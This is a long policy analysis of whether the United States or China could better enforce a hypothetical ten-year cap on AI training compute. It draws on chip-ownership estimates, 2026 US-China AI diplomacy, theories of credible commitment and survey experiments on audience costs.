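# Could China or the United States Better Carry Out a Limit on AI Computing Power?

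## What a compute cap would ask of each government

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power a state allows for AI. It could apply to each training run (the long calculation that produces a model), each data centre or a whole country. No state has tried one. Any serious attempt would have to include the United States and China. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, places nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models, the most capable of their day, in those two countries as of August 2026.

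If the two governments signed a cap, each would have to make its own companies, agencies and local authorities obey it for years, while seeing little of its rival's efforts to do the same. People disagree about which government could do that better, partly because they don't spell out what the job involves.

### Why a government can count chips

AI developers work with data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy for almost nothing and send across a border unseen, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make them easier to regulate. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A government can deny someone access to physical chips. Officials can measure and report computing power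 as a number. And a handful of firms dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, so a regulator can start with a short list of sellers.

The unit of measurement is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The size of a training run is the total FLOP its chips perform, however many chips there are and however long they take.

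Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governing AI through compute has limits. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, and some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little of it. A cap fixed in FLOP would therefore allow more capable models each year. This is a reason to doubt how much good a cap would do, but it applies equally to the United States and China, so it does little to settle which of them could enforce one.

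### The reference cap

Comparing two governments requires a specific promise for them to keep. The reference cap is a made-up agreement with these terms:

- Neither country allows a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Each country registers all its large clusters of AI chips, a cluster being a group of chips that work as a single system.
- Each country admits inspectors.
- Each country penalises breaches.
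- The agreement lasts ten years.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would take about 33 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP if training achieved 35% of the rated speed. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, that rating is about the same as that of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a yardstick. Training runs below the rated speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

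100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.86 million seconds ≈ 33 days

A cluster of that size is no longer unusual. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts leading American training runs at about 100,000 chips and anticipates clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. A cluster of 300,000 would reach the ceiling in 11 days, and one of 500,000 in 7. A cluster of only 10,000 chips would take about 11 months, still well within the life of the agreement, so the register would have to cover sites far smaller than the famous ones.

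Negotiators would have to agree on two inputs to this calculation, the chip's speed and its utilisation rate. A chip's rated speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and CSIS credits the same H100 with 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would cut the 33 days to about 8. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls the choice of utilisation rate "quite contested" and assumes 40–70% for chips that serve finished models to users. At 70%, the worked example would take 17 days instead of 33. If an agreement set a ceiling in FLOP without saying how to count them, each side could pick the convention that suited it.

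### The duties

Each government would first have to pass rules on what cloud companies may run, because a promise between presidents does not bind those companies.

Each government would have to find the chips, which is easier because they use so much power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that all the chips the research group Epoch AI had then counted needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. (An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the computing speed of one H100.) At that ratio, a 100,000-chip cluster draws nearly 70 megawatts. Harithas thinks China could still hide such a load by placing clusters in aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near big hydroelectric dams, where the consumption would look ordinary. He is an American analyst imagining himself as a Chinese planner, and he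 cites no cluster hidden in this way, so his scenario is better read as advice for designing inspections. Registers of chips also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a perfect register from January of that year would have covered a third of the stock by December.

To stop a forbidden run, someone with legal authority has to learn within days that it is approaching the cap, and has to be able to halt it. An agency that must give sixty days' notice could not act until the model already existed. Sastry and colleagues describe technical tools that could help: mandatory reports from cloud providers and developers, physical limits on the networking between chips, remote enforcement built into the hardware, and controls that require several parties to consent before a risky run can start. They add that these tools vary a good deal in readiness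 and that some still need fundamental research. For now, a state would depend mostly on officials, paperwork and site visits.

The state then has to penalize violators, including national champions and its own laboratories. Finally, it has to keep doing all this after its leaders change. Any ten-year period contains two or three American presidential elections and two congresses of the Chinese Communist Party, which meet every five years to settle the party's leadership.

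### Obedience at home and belief abroad

Much of the debate over which country would be the better partner confuses implementation capacity with credibility. Implementation capacity is a government's ability to make everyone under its authority obey what it has promised abroad. Credibility is how much reason the other side has to believe that the government will keep its promise over time. A government needs capacity to pass rules, find chips, halt training runs and punish breaches. Whether it would keep doing so for a decade, through new leaders and new temptations to break the cap, is mainly a question of credibility.

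A government may be able to enforce a cap but unable to convince others that it will keep the cap in place, or the reverse. Officials who can close a data centre with a phone call can reopen it just as easily, while a legislature that takes two years to pass a law may take just as long to repeal it. The two abilities are also connected, because nobody should rely on a promise from a state that cannot find its own chips, however sincere its leaders are. Inspectors can make up for some missing trust, but they would have little time. In the worked example, a team that visited every three months could learn of a 33-day run two months after it ended.

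According to one view, China's central control makes it the more reliable of the two countries. The Communist Party stands above the ministries, provinces, courts and companies, so its leaders' orders can readily reach everyone who owns a chip. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and Congress to pass the laws to carry it out, and must then deal with private firms that can lobby and sue.

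The opposing view is that democratic promises are more credible because they are harder to break. Voters can punish a leader for publicly going back on a promise (political scientists call this penalty an audience cost), courts can hold officials to a statute, and a legislature can refuse to repeal it. If Chinese leaders tired of a cap, nobody in China would have comparable power to hold them to it.

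Both positions could be right, because the case for China is mostly about its capacity to impose a cap, while the case for the United States is mostly about the credibility of its commitment to keep one. A negotiator who believed both would have to decide whether an American deadlock or a Chinese change of mind was the greater danger.

### Who holds the chips

How much work a cap would require of a government depends on who owns the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents, up from 63% in early 2024. Washington would have few owners to regulate, but the owner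 of a chip is often not the company training on it. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its compute from Google and Amazon. American rules would have to bind both the companies that own the chips and the companies that rent them.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total by the same count, or about a million H100-equivalents. That figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, and leaves out smuggled hardware and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to count everything and estimated 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

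| Source of China's compute | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | What a register would run into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, legally bought | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' filings show most of them |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Owners have reason to hide them |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Many makers, uncertain real performance |
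| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | The chips stand in other countries |

The smuggled chips would be the most awkward to register. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Either range spans more than a million H100-equivalents, enough for ten clusters of the size in the worked example. A Chinese firm that declared such chips would also give American investigators evidence of an export violation. Beijing could offer an amnesty under Chinese law but not under American law.

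When computing capacity is rented, it is unclear which government should register the chips. ChinaTalk's largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which it associates with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and with Oracle. An agreement could assign such a site to the user's country, the owner's country or the country where it is located. The American government already claims some authority over overseas sites. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

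CSIS names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as confirmed buyers of Nvidia chips inside China. The state also builds computing capacity itself. In 2022 it launched the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to pool capacity across the country much as a grid pools electricity. Beijing also has some practice in counting computing capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a total of 788 quintillion FLOP per second in June 2025, released at a Chinese industry conference. That equals 788,000 chips of the kind in the worked example. It is unclear how many smuggled chips the total includes.

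Raw chip counts understate the American lead. CSIS projected 14.3 million American chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones for the end of 2025, a ratio of three to one. But many of the Chinese chips were weak models that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. ChinaTalk estimates that 1.5 million of its H20 chips amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by computing speed, the five American companies' lead over everything in China is closer to eight to one. The reference cap would leave that lead in place because it limits the size of each run but not the number of runs.

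### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The two governments have not agreed to a compute cap, and they have agreed on little else about AI. In November 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz on this autumn's talks. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

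During Xi's September visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. It was still not operating by mid-November, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

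President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but, as Centrum.cz points out, did not mention limits on military systems. An unwritten agreement is a weak basis for credibility, because neither side could later point to a text that the other had broken.

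Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese news site, gave 27 November as the confirmed date for the next round of the US-China AI dialogue, after a September session led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, proposes that the talks take up what developers must do before they release a system. Like a compute cap, this would put a duty on companies, but it would not limit computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, does not expect such a limit soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China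 AI safety talks*, he calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

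## Theories of why governments keep or break promises

No government has yet had to keep a promise to limit AI compute, so predictions about how the United States or China would behave rely on general theories of why governments keep or break promises. Political scientists and economic historians developed these theories by studying military crises, royal debts and trade talks. Each theory needs adjusting to fit the reference cap, and some of the adjustments weaken the conclusions people usually draw from it.

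### Punishment by an audience at home

Most arguments for the credibility of democratic promises go back to the 1994 model of military crises in Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. A leader who does not intend to fight still has reason to say that he will, so his rival learns little from his words. Fearon showed that such words can be informative if a leader who backs down incurs an audience cost. In his model, a crisis is a war of attrition in which each of two leaders chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down rises the longer the public confrontation lasts.

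Rising audience costs make a threat believable in two ways. First, a bluffer wants to back down early, while these costs are still low, so a rival can infer that a leader who keeps escalating in public is probably prepared to fight. Second, public threats can make a leader prefer war to backing down. Suppose he counts war as a loss of 8, in units of whatever he cares about, and giving up the disputed territory as a loss of 5, so he would give up the territory. If a month of public threats adds an audience cost of 4, giving it up becomes a loss of 9, and he would rather fight. A rival who can see this has good reason to concede.

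Fearon suggested, as a plausible working hypothesis, that democracies have the advantage here because more people can remove their leaders. But his model applies to any leader with an audience, and his examples of audiences include kings, rival ministers and politburos as well as voters.

### A promise of restraint is harder to police

Fearon's theory is somewhat less persuasive when applied to the reference cap, because it is about leaders who threaten to act. Under the cap, leaders would promise not to act for ten years, inside buildings that few outsiders may enter. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, note that work on audience costs generally treats threats differently from promises, and they study only threats.

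It is much easier to see whether a government has sent a fleet by a deadline than whether someone has carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Voters can punish a government only for the breaches they hear about, so the chance of exposure matters as much as the size of the punishment.

The promise may also outlast the leader's time in office. In a crisis that lasts a few weeks, the same leader makes a threat and decides whether to back down. A president who took office in the fifth year of a cap would not have made the promise, and might have won the election by attacking it. Personal reputation could bind a Chinese leader for longer. China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, so whoever signs the agreement could still be in office when it expires.

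A leader who retreats from a threat looks weak, but one who breaks a promise to cap computing power can look good, because he gets a more powerful model and can tell the public that he refused to let a foreign rival hold the country back.

### When cheating pays

A simple inequality captures the choice. A leader cheats in secret if:

gain > chance of exposure × audience cost

The numbers below are illustrative and measure whatever the leader values, chiefly staying in power. The leader gains 10 units from one forbidden training run in every case.

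| Situation | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected cost | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret run, free press, annoyed voters | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Keeps the promise |
| Secret run, closed system, furious colleagues | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Cheats |
| Open exit that half the voters approve | 1 | 5 | 5 | Leaves |

The leader in the closed system cheats despite facing the harsher punishment, because he will probably get away with it. Inspectors could deter him. If they raised the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.4, his expected punishment would rise from 6 to 12 and cheating would no longer be worthwhile. They would expose cheating as reporters and opposition politicians do in the open country.

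That job can't be taken for granted in a democracy either. In a formal model by Slantchev, citizens learn about the quality of a policy from politicians, who have motives to mislead them, and from the media, whose reports are noisy and possibly biased. Democratic leaders can generate audience costs in his model because of the media, and how well they can do so depends on the legal protections that keep politicians from manipulating the press. At a cost of 20, an elected leader cheats if the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance could easily be that low for a training run in a classified government laboratory, where staff risk prison if they talk, even if it is much higher at a listed company with thousands of employees.

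Inspectors cannot help when a leader openly withdraws from an agreement. He announces the decision himself, so exposure is certain, but the punishment is mild because half the voters agree with him.

### Autocrats who answer to their colleagues

Snyder and Borghard allow that authoritarian leaders who are accountable to domestic elites may be able to bind themselves much as democratic leaders do. This gives some support to the penalty of 30 in the closed system, which needs defending because many people assume that a dictator faces no penalty for breaking his word.

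Scholars of authoritarian politics treat the removal of a leader as a coordination problem. An official who moves against the leader alone risks prison or death, while one who joins a winning majority may gain influence under the successor. Removal therefore depends largely on whether officials can safely sound each other out and would keep their posts afterwards. Neither is possible if the leader personally controls the secret police and all promotions.

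The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, the Central Committee and the regional party apparatus. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs. Argentina's military junta ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and filled high offices with relatives, which left nobody able to punish him.

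China has the same kind of party bodies that removed Khrushchev. Their power over Xi depends on how much he personally controls the security services and promotions, which outsiders struggle to judge, so the possibility that they could remove him gives foreign governments little reassurance. His colleagues would also have to object to the breach, and Politburo members who wanted Chinese AI to overtake American AI might well have asked for the prohibited training run.

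### Leaders who leave themselves a way out

Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much even in democracies. They examined crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, choosing cases that should have favored the theory, and found hardly any in which the fear of punishment for an empty threat made much difference. They found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. When voters were angry, they had usually wanted a hard line before the leader made the threat.

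Leaders also avoid making clear commitments. The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which ruled out almost nothing. Leaders who commit themselves can often say that the facts have changed. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there.

An American president bound by the reference cap would have similar ways out. He could count FLOP by whichever convention gave the lowest total, or describe one long run as two shorter ones. He could also say that secret intelligence showed China had cheated first, which voters could not check. Survey experiments have tested how far the public accepts such excuses.

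A cap on computing power can be defined more precisely than a threat made in a crisis. Leaders improvise such threats under pressure and want them vague, because they are still finding out how far the other side will go. Negotiators writing a treaty have months to define a training run and agree how to count its FLOP, and every definition they settle removes an excuse for breaking the cap. They can do much less about a leader who openly calls the cap a mistake.

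### Rules that a ruler cannot change alone

If punishment won't stop a government from openly leaving an agreement, the alternative is to take the decision out of the leader's hands. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that a ruler can make a promise credible either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting constraints that prevent him from breaking his word. They think the first way seldom lasts, because rulers in early modern Europe were often at war, and a king whose throne was in danger cared more about raising money immediately than about protecting his future credit.

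The same thing can happen in the worked example, because the gain from cheating comes early and the punishment late. A leader who fears for his country's survival might count future losses at half their value. The expected loss of 12 that kept the elected leader honest then falls to 6, and he cheats. A president who believed his rival was a few months from a decisive lead in AI would be in much the same position as a king at war.

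North and Weingast's evidence comes from English royal debt. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown did not repay the loan until 1628. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6–8% by the end of the decade. A war with France explains why the government wanted more money, but not why lenders charged less interest. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as a safer borrower.

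North and Weingast concede that their history leans towards the winners' view of events, and that the later Stuart kings could raise substantial loans until a partial default in 1672. Their basic point is still a serious problem for anyone who would rely on Beijing. A government that can rewrite any rule at will struggles to make promises that others will trust, even if it is sincere when it makes them.

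The English case doesn't fully apply to the United States, though. Parliament represented the wealthy people who lent the Crown money, so the creditors could block a default themselves. Under a compute cap, an American breach would hurt the Chinese government, which has no votes in Congress. Many who do have influence there, including the companies that own the chips, might gain from a breach. A statute would protect Beijing only as long as enough Americans wanted the cap for their own reasons.

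### Consents to enter and consents to leave

A veto player, a term the political scientist George Tsebelis made standard, is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy. Veto players slow down both the making and the breaking of promises. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a negotiator as playing at two tables, one with foreigners and one with his own legislators, agencies and interest groups. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home the win-set. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

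The American win-set is small by design, since 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. Putnam thinks this makes foreign governments warier of dealing with Washington, because they have to fear what he calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator means to keep a promise but can't get it approved. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to go along. Putnam also notes that a negotiator who has changed his mind may present his own refusal as involuntary. A president who no longer wanted a compute cap could let the Senate take the blame.

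A government with few veto players can agree to more and deliver it faster, which is the main argument for China. But such a government has less bargaining power. American officials told Panama in the 1970s that any canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators, and an entrenched dictatorship can't plausibly claim a similar constraint. Beijing might therefore be easier to reach an agreement with, but give up more than it wanted.

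Suppose that in any year each of three bodies has a one-in-five chance of wanting to leave an agreement, independently of the others:

- If all three must agree, the chance of an exit is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% a year, or about 8% over ten years.
- If one of them can act alone, the chance is 20% a year, or about 89% over ten years.

The number of consents required also affects how easily a country joins an agreement. A country that needs three consents to join and three to leave rarely does either, while one that needs a single consent for each does both easily, which roughly describes China if a single leadership group decides everything. The worst arrangement for a foreign partner is three consents to join and one to leave. American presidents have claimed the power to withdraw from treaties without going back to the Senate, so a cap that existed only as a treaty could end up with that arrangement.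 A cap that Congress had also written into a statute would be harder to drop, because Congress would have to repeal it.

Real veto players are not independent. When one party holds the White House and both chambers of Congress, all three may want to abandon the commitment in the same year, and the 8% figure is then much too optimistic.

Putnam's main case shows that an American promise can survive a hostile Congress. At the 1978 Bonn summit, President Jimmy Carter promised to end controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, in return for economic stimulus from West Germany and Japan. Both countries enacted their stimulus more than six months before he acted. Congress had long opposed decontrol, and once Carter had the stimulus he had a strong incentive to drop the pledge. In April 1979 he used his administrative powers to phase out the controls, and American prices reached world levels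 by October 1981, a little later than promised.

In Putnam's account, the promise held because a powerful minority in each government already favoured the policy and used the foreign commitment to win the argument at home. A compute cap would be more likely to hold if officials or companies in both countries wanted one for their own reasons.

### Breach without bad faith

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states often miss their treaty obligations without anyone choosing to break them or refusing to approve them. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may change faster than the treaty allows for. On this view, penalties do little good, and clearer rules and practical help do more.

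Under the reference cap, two honest governments could read the FLOP ceiling differently or fall behind in registering chips as the stock grew. A provincial government might also hide a cluster of smuggled chips from its own capital, and political consequences for the national leader would not help him find it.

Chayes and Chayes would judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is acceptable given what the treaty is meant to protect, rather than insist on strict observance. That standard suits pollution, where one factory's excess adds little to the total, better than it suits training runs, where a single secret run at ten times the ceiling might matter more than a thousand late registration forms.

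They also maintain that nobody can measure how well states comply with agreements in general, and that "most states comply" and "states cheat whenever it suits them" are assumptions that counting cases could not prove or disprove. This is partly because governments mostly sign agreements to do what they are already willing to do. If a cap were set far above any run that either country's developers had planned, nobody would break it, and nobody would learn how the two governments behave when they are tempted to exceed a limit. The reference cap would be a harder test, since the leading American developers could already exceed it.

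The more an agreement requires of governments, the more it depends on consequences for cheating. According to Dai, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom showed that the expectation of punishment after any dramatic breach played an important role in compliance with some US-Soviet arms control agreements. These agreements had no formal enforcement provisions, but each side could expect the other to respond.

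Retaliation adds a loss to the worked example that doesn't depend on voters or colleagues at home. Suppose the other country would drop its own limits if it discovered a breach. A leader who would otherwise leave openly would stay in if he expected to lose more than 5 from that response. A leader cheating secretly in the closed system would have to expect a loss above 20, because he would face it only one time in five. Retaliation therefore deters open exits much better than hidden runs, for which the parties would still need inspectors.

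### What each side has to assume

The argument for China as the more reliable party depends on its leaders continuing to want the cap. If they lost interest, they could exempt a favoured laboratory without telling anyone. Anyone who trusts Beijing on these grounds needs a separate reason to think its leaders will stay interested for ten years, such as their fear of losing control of AI or the prospect of an American response. The argument also depends on orders from the central government reaching whoever is running the chips.

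Those who prefer American promises assume that someone in the United States will discover a breach and object to it because it breaks a promise. They also assume that leaving an agreement requires about as many approvals as joining it. If voters care more about beating China than about a president's consistency, the audience cost, meaning the domestic political penalty for breaking a promise, falls towards 5, its value for an open exit. The limit is then protected only by what Congress has put into law.

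Both arguments hold only if the other government understands these domestic politics, and it may not. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn, allies who talked constantly, were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more unified than it is. A Chinese official who believed that American judges do what the president wants would not be reassured by a statute that those judges could enforce. Likewise, if an American official believed that Xi controls every province, he or she would assume that Xi had approved a computing cluster hidden in an aluminium smelter.

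## Survey experiments on whether the public punishes broken promises

The theory of audience costs assumes that people object when their leader says one thing and does another. Real crises are a poor test of this, because a leader who expects trouble over an empty threat will usually not make one. Political scientists therefore use survey experiments, in which they give each respondent one of several versions of a story and compare the answers. Because the versions are assigned at random, a large difference between the groups must come from the difference in the stories. The stories deal with invasions, territorial disputes, peacekeeping and trade, so applying the results to a compute cap needs some justification.

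### Breaking a threat and breaking a promise of restraint

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that Americans punish empty threats. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In some versions the president stays out, and in others he threatens the invader and then backs down. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after an empty verbal threat than after staying out, and 32 points higher when the president had used force and lost American soldiers before retreating.

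A compute cap is a promise not to do something. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested a promise of that kind with 2,226 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiment used much the same invasion story. Some respondents read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and some of those then read that he sent troops anyway.

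| What the president said | What he then did | Reason given | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | None | 51% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |
| Will intervene | Sent troops | None | 53% |
| Will intervene | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| Will intervene | Stayed out | New information | 65% |

To isolate the penalty for inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Among those who stayed out, the one who had threatened to intervene lost 22 points. Among those who sent troops, the one who had promised to stay out lost 12. Respondents therefore punished a broken promise of restraint about half as much as an empty threat. Even 12 points may overstate the penalty for breaking the promise, since the other president who sent troops had kept his word and may have earned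 some credit for it.

The sample was also unusually young, with about 86% of respondents under 44, compared with 44% of American adults, although the results looked similar when the researchers split the sample by gender or education. A more serious doubt comes from other researchers who repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They again found a penalty for empty threats. But in the test closest to a promise of restraint, they did not reproduce the original result, as respondents were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who acted consistently.

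Levy and colleagues suggest that one reason for the smaller penalty may be that respondents heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", so sending troops later did not seem like a clear breach. If so, a ten-year ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would be a stronger commitment than the promise in their experiment, because it states how long it lasts.

### The excuse of new information

In the last row of the table, the president claimed to have learned that intervening was not in the American interest, and military experts agreed with him. His approval was 14 points higher than that of a president who had stayed out from the start. The same excuse brought approval of the president who broke his promise of restraint back to 51%, statistically indistinguishable from the 53% for one who kept a threat.

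Levy and colleagues borrowed this test from Levendusky and Horowitz, who introduced it in 2012. In that American experiment, 33% approved of a president who never got involved and 39% approved of one who made a threat, cited new information and backed down. The gap was too small to rule out chance, but there was no sign of a penalty.

In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty on its own, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more.

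The American public might be just as quick to accept a president's claim that China had cheated on a compute cap first. According to a summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, parallel survey experiments in China and the United States found signs of a security dilemma in both publics, a tendency to see a rival's defensive steps as threats. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective sometimes made this worse.

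The experiments probably overstate how well excuses work, because respondents hear the president's reason and nobody disputes it. In a real breach of a cap, opposition politicians, former officials and the Chinese government would all offer their own versions. Inspectors' reports would matter because voters could compare them with a president's claim of secret intelligence.

### What people object to

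Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that the fall in approval measured by the usual design mixes two reactions. Some people punish the president for inconsistency, while others punish him for threatening force in the first place. Kertzer and Brutger call the second reaction a belligerence cost. A respondent who hates war will mark down a president who threatens and retreats, even though she is relieved that he retreated.

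Judgments about a leader's competence also make the results harder to interpret. Of the people who disapproved in Tomz's experiment, 72% objected to the president saying one thing and doing another, but the figure drops to 61% without those who thought he had misread the situation. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, attributes most of the penalty to perceived incompetence.

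Both points weaken the case for a cap. Some voters would dislike a president for having signed it, and leaving it would win them back. If others punish a broken promise because it makes the president look inept, a successor can say the previous president was the inept one. In the stories that Tomz and Levy used, the same president makes and breaks the commitment, so their experiments don't measure how voters would treat a successor.

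The experiment closest in form to a compute cap is in *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014), which concerns international agreements rather than military threats. Chaudoin notes that people care about policies as well as consistency. In his trade experiment, respondents who already had a view on trade policy reacted little to news that a leader had broken an agreement. The reaction the theory predicts came mainly from people without a view. This suggests that a president who abandoned the cap would face little extra anger from people who had always opposed it, and that those who had always supported it would be angry mostly because they wanted AI limited.

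If that is right, the security of an American cap depends on how much voters support it. Party loyalty seems to matter less than one might expect. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment, conducted during the 2016 presidential transition, in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs.

### Chinese respondents

Li and Chen (2021) gave Tomz's invasion story, with China in place of the United States, to 3,261 Chinese adults in 2014. Their 2018 preprint, *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, gives the detailed results. An empty verbal threat raised disapproval by 12 points, compared with 16 in the United States. The gap was wider at higher levels of escalation. When the government had used force and lost soldiers before retreating, disapproval rose by 13 points in China and 32 in the United States.

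The Chinese result also varied by survey wave. The verbal threat raised disapproval by 5.6 points in February, which was not statistically significant, and by 14 points in October. Most of the added disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral, whereas in the American survey the president lost people who would have approved.

Li and Chen worried that the story made little sense in a country whose official policy is not to intervene abroad. In May 2015 they gave 2,114 respondents a second story, about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. In one version China stays out. In the others it promises troops and then never sends them, withdraws them halfway, or keeps its promise. The mission fails in every version. Compared with staying out, disapproval was 7 points higher when China never sent the troops and 10 points higher when it withdrew them, an average of 8.7. Sending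 the troops as promised made no difference to disapproval.

This is the most useful Chinese result for a cap because it involves a promise to an international body, although the promise was to act, whereas a cap is a promise to refrain. The penalty was modest, as only 264 of the 1,057 people who read about a broken promise (25%) disapproved. Among the 256 who gave a usable reason, 62% mentioned China's reputation or credibility abroad. At the end, 78% of respondents said that countries must honour their commitments, while 17% said that it depends on the situation. Chinese citizens, or at least those in online panels, therefore appear to share the norm on which the theory relies.

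Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, have since designed an eight-condition experiment for Chinese respondents. In the case closest to breaching a cap on computing power, a government pledges restraint and then escalates. The experiment also varies the official justification. It is set in a territorial dispute, where nationalism may lead respondents to favour the escalation.

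*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment about a clash with Japan, which tested ways to make a retreat easier for the Chinese public to accept. The results suggest that Beijing could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of war, appealing to China's peaceful identity, accepting UN mediation or stressing the economic cost of fighting. American military threats risked making respondents more hostile.

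*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. They also approved more of restraint when the government presented it as a step towards future success.

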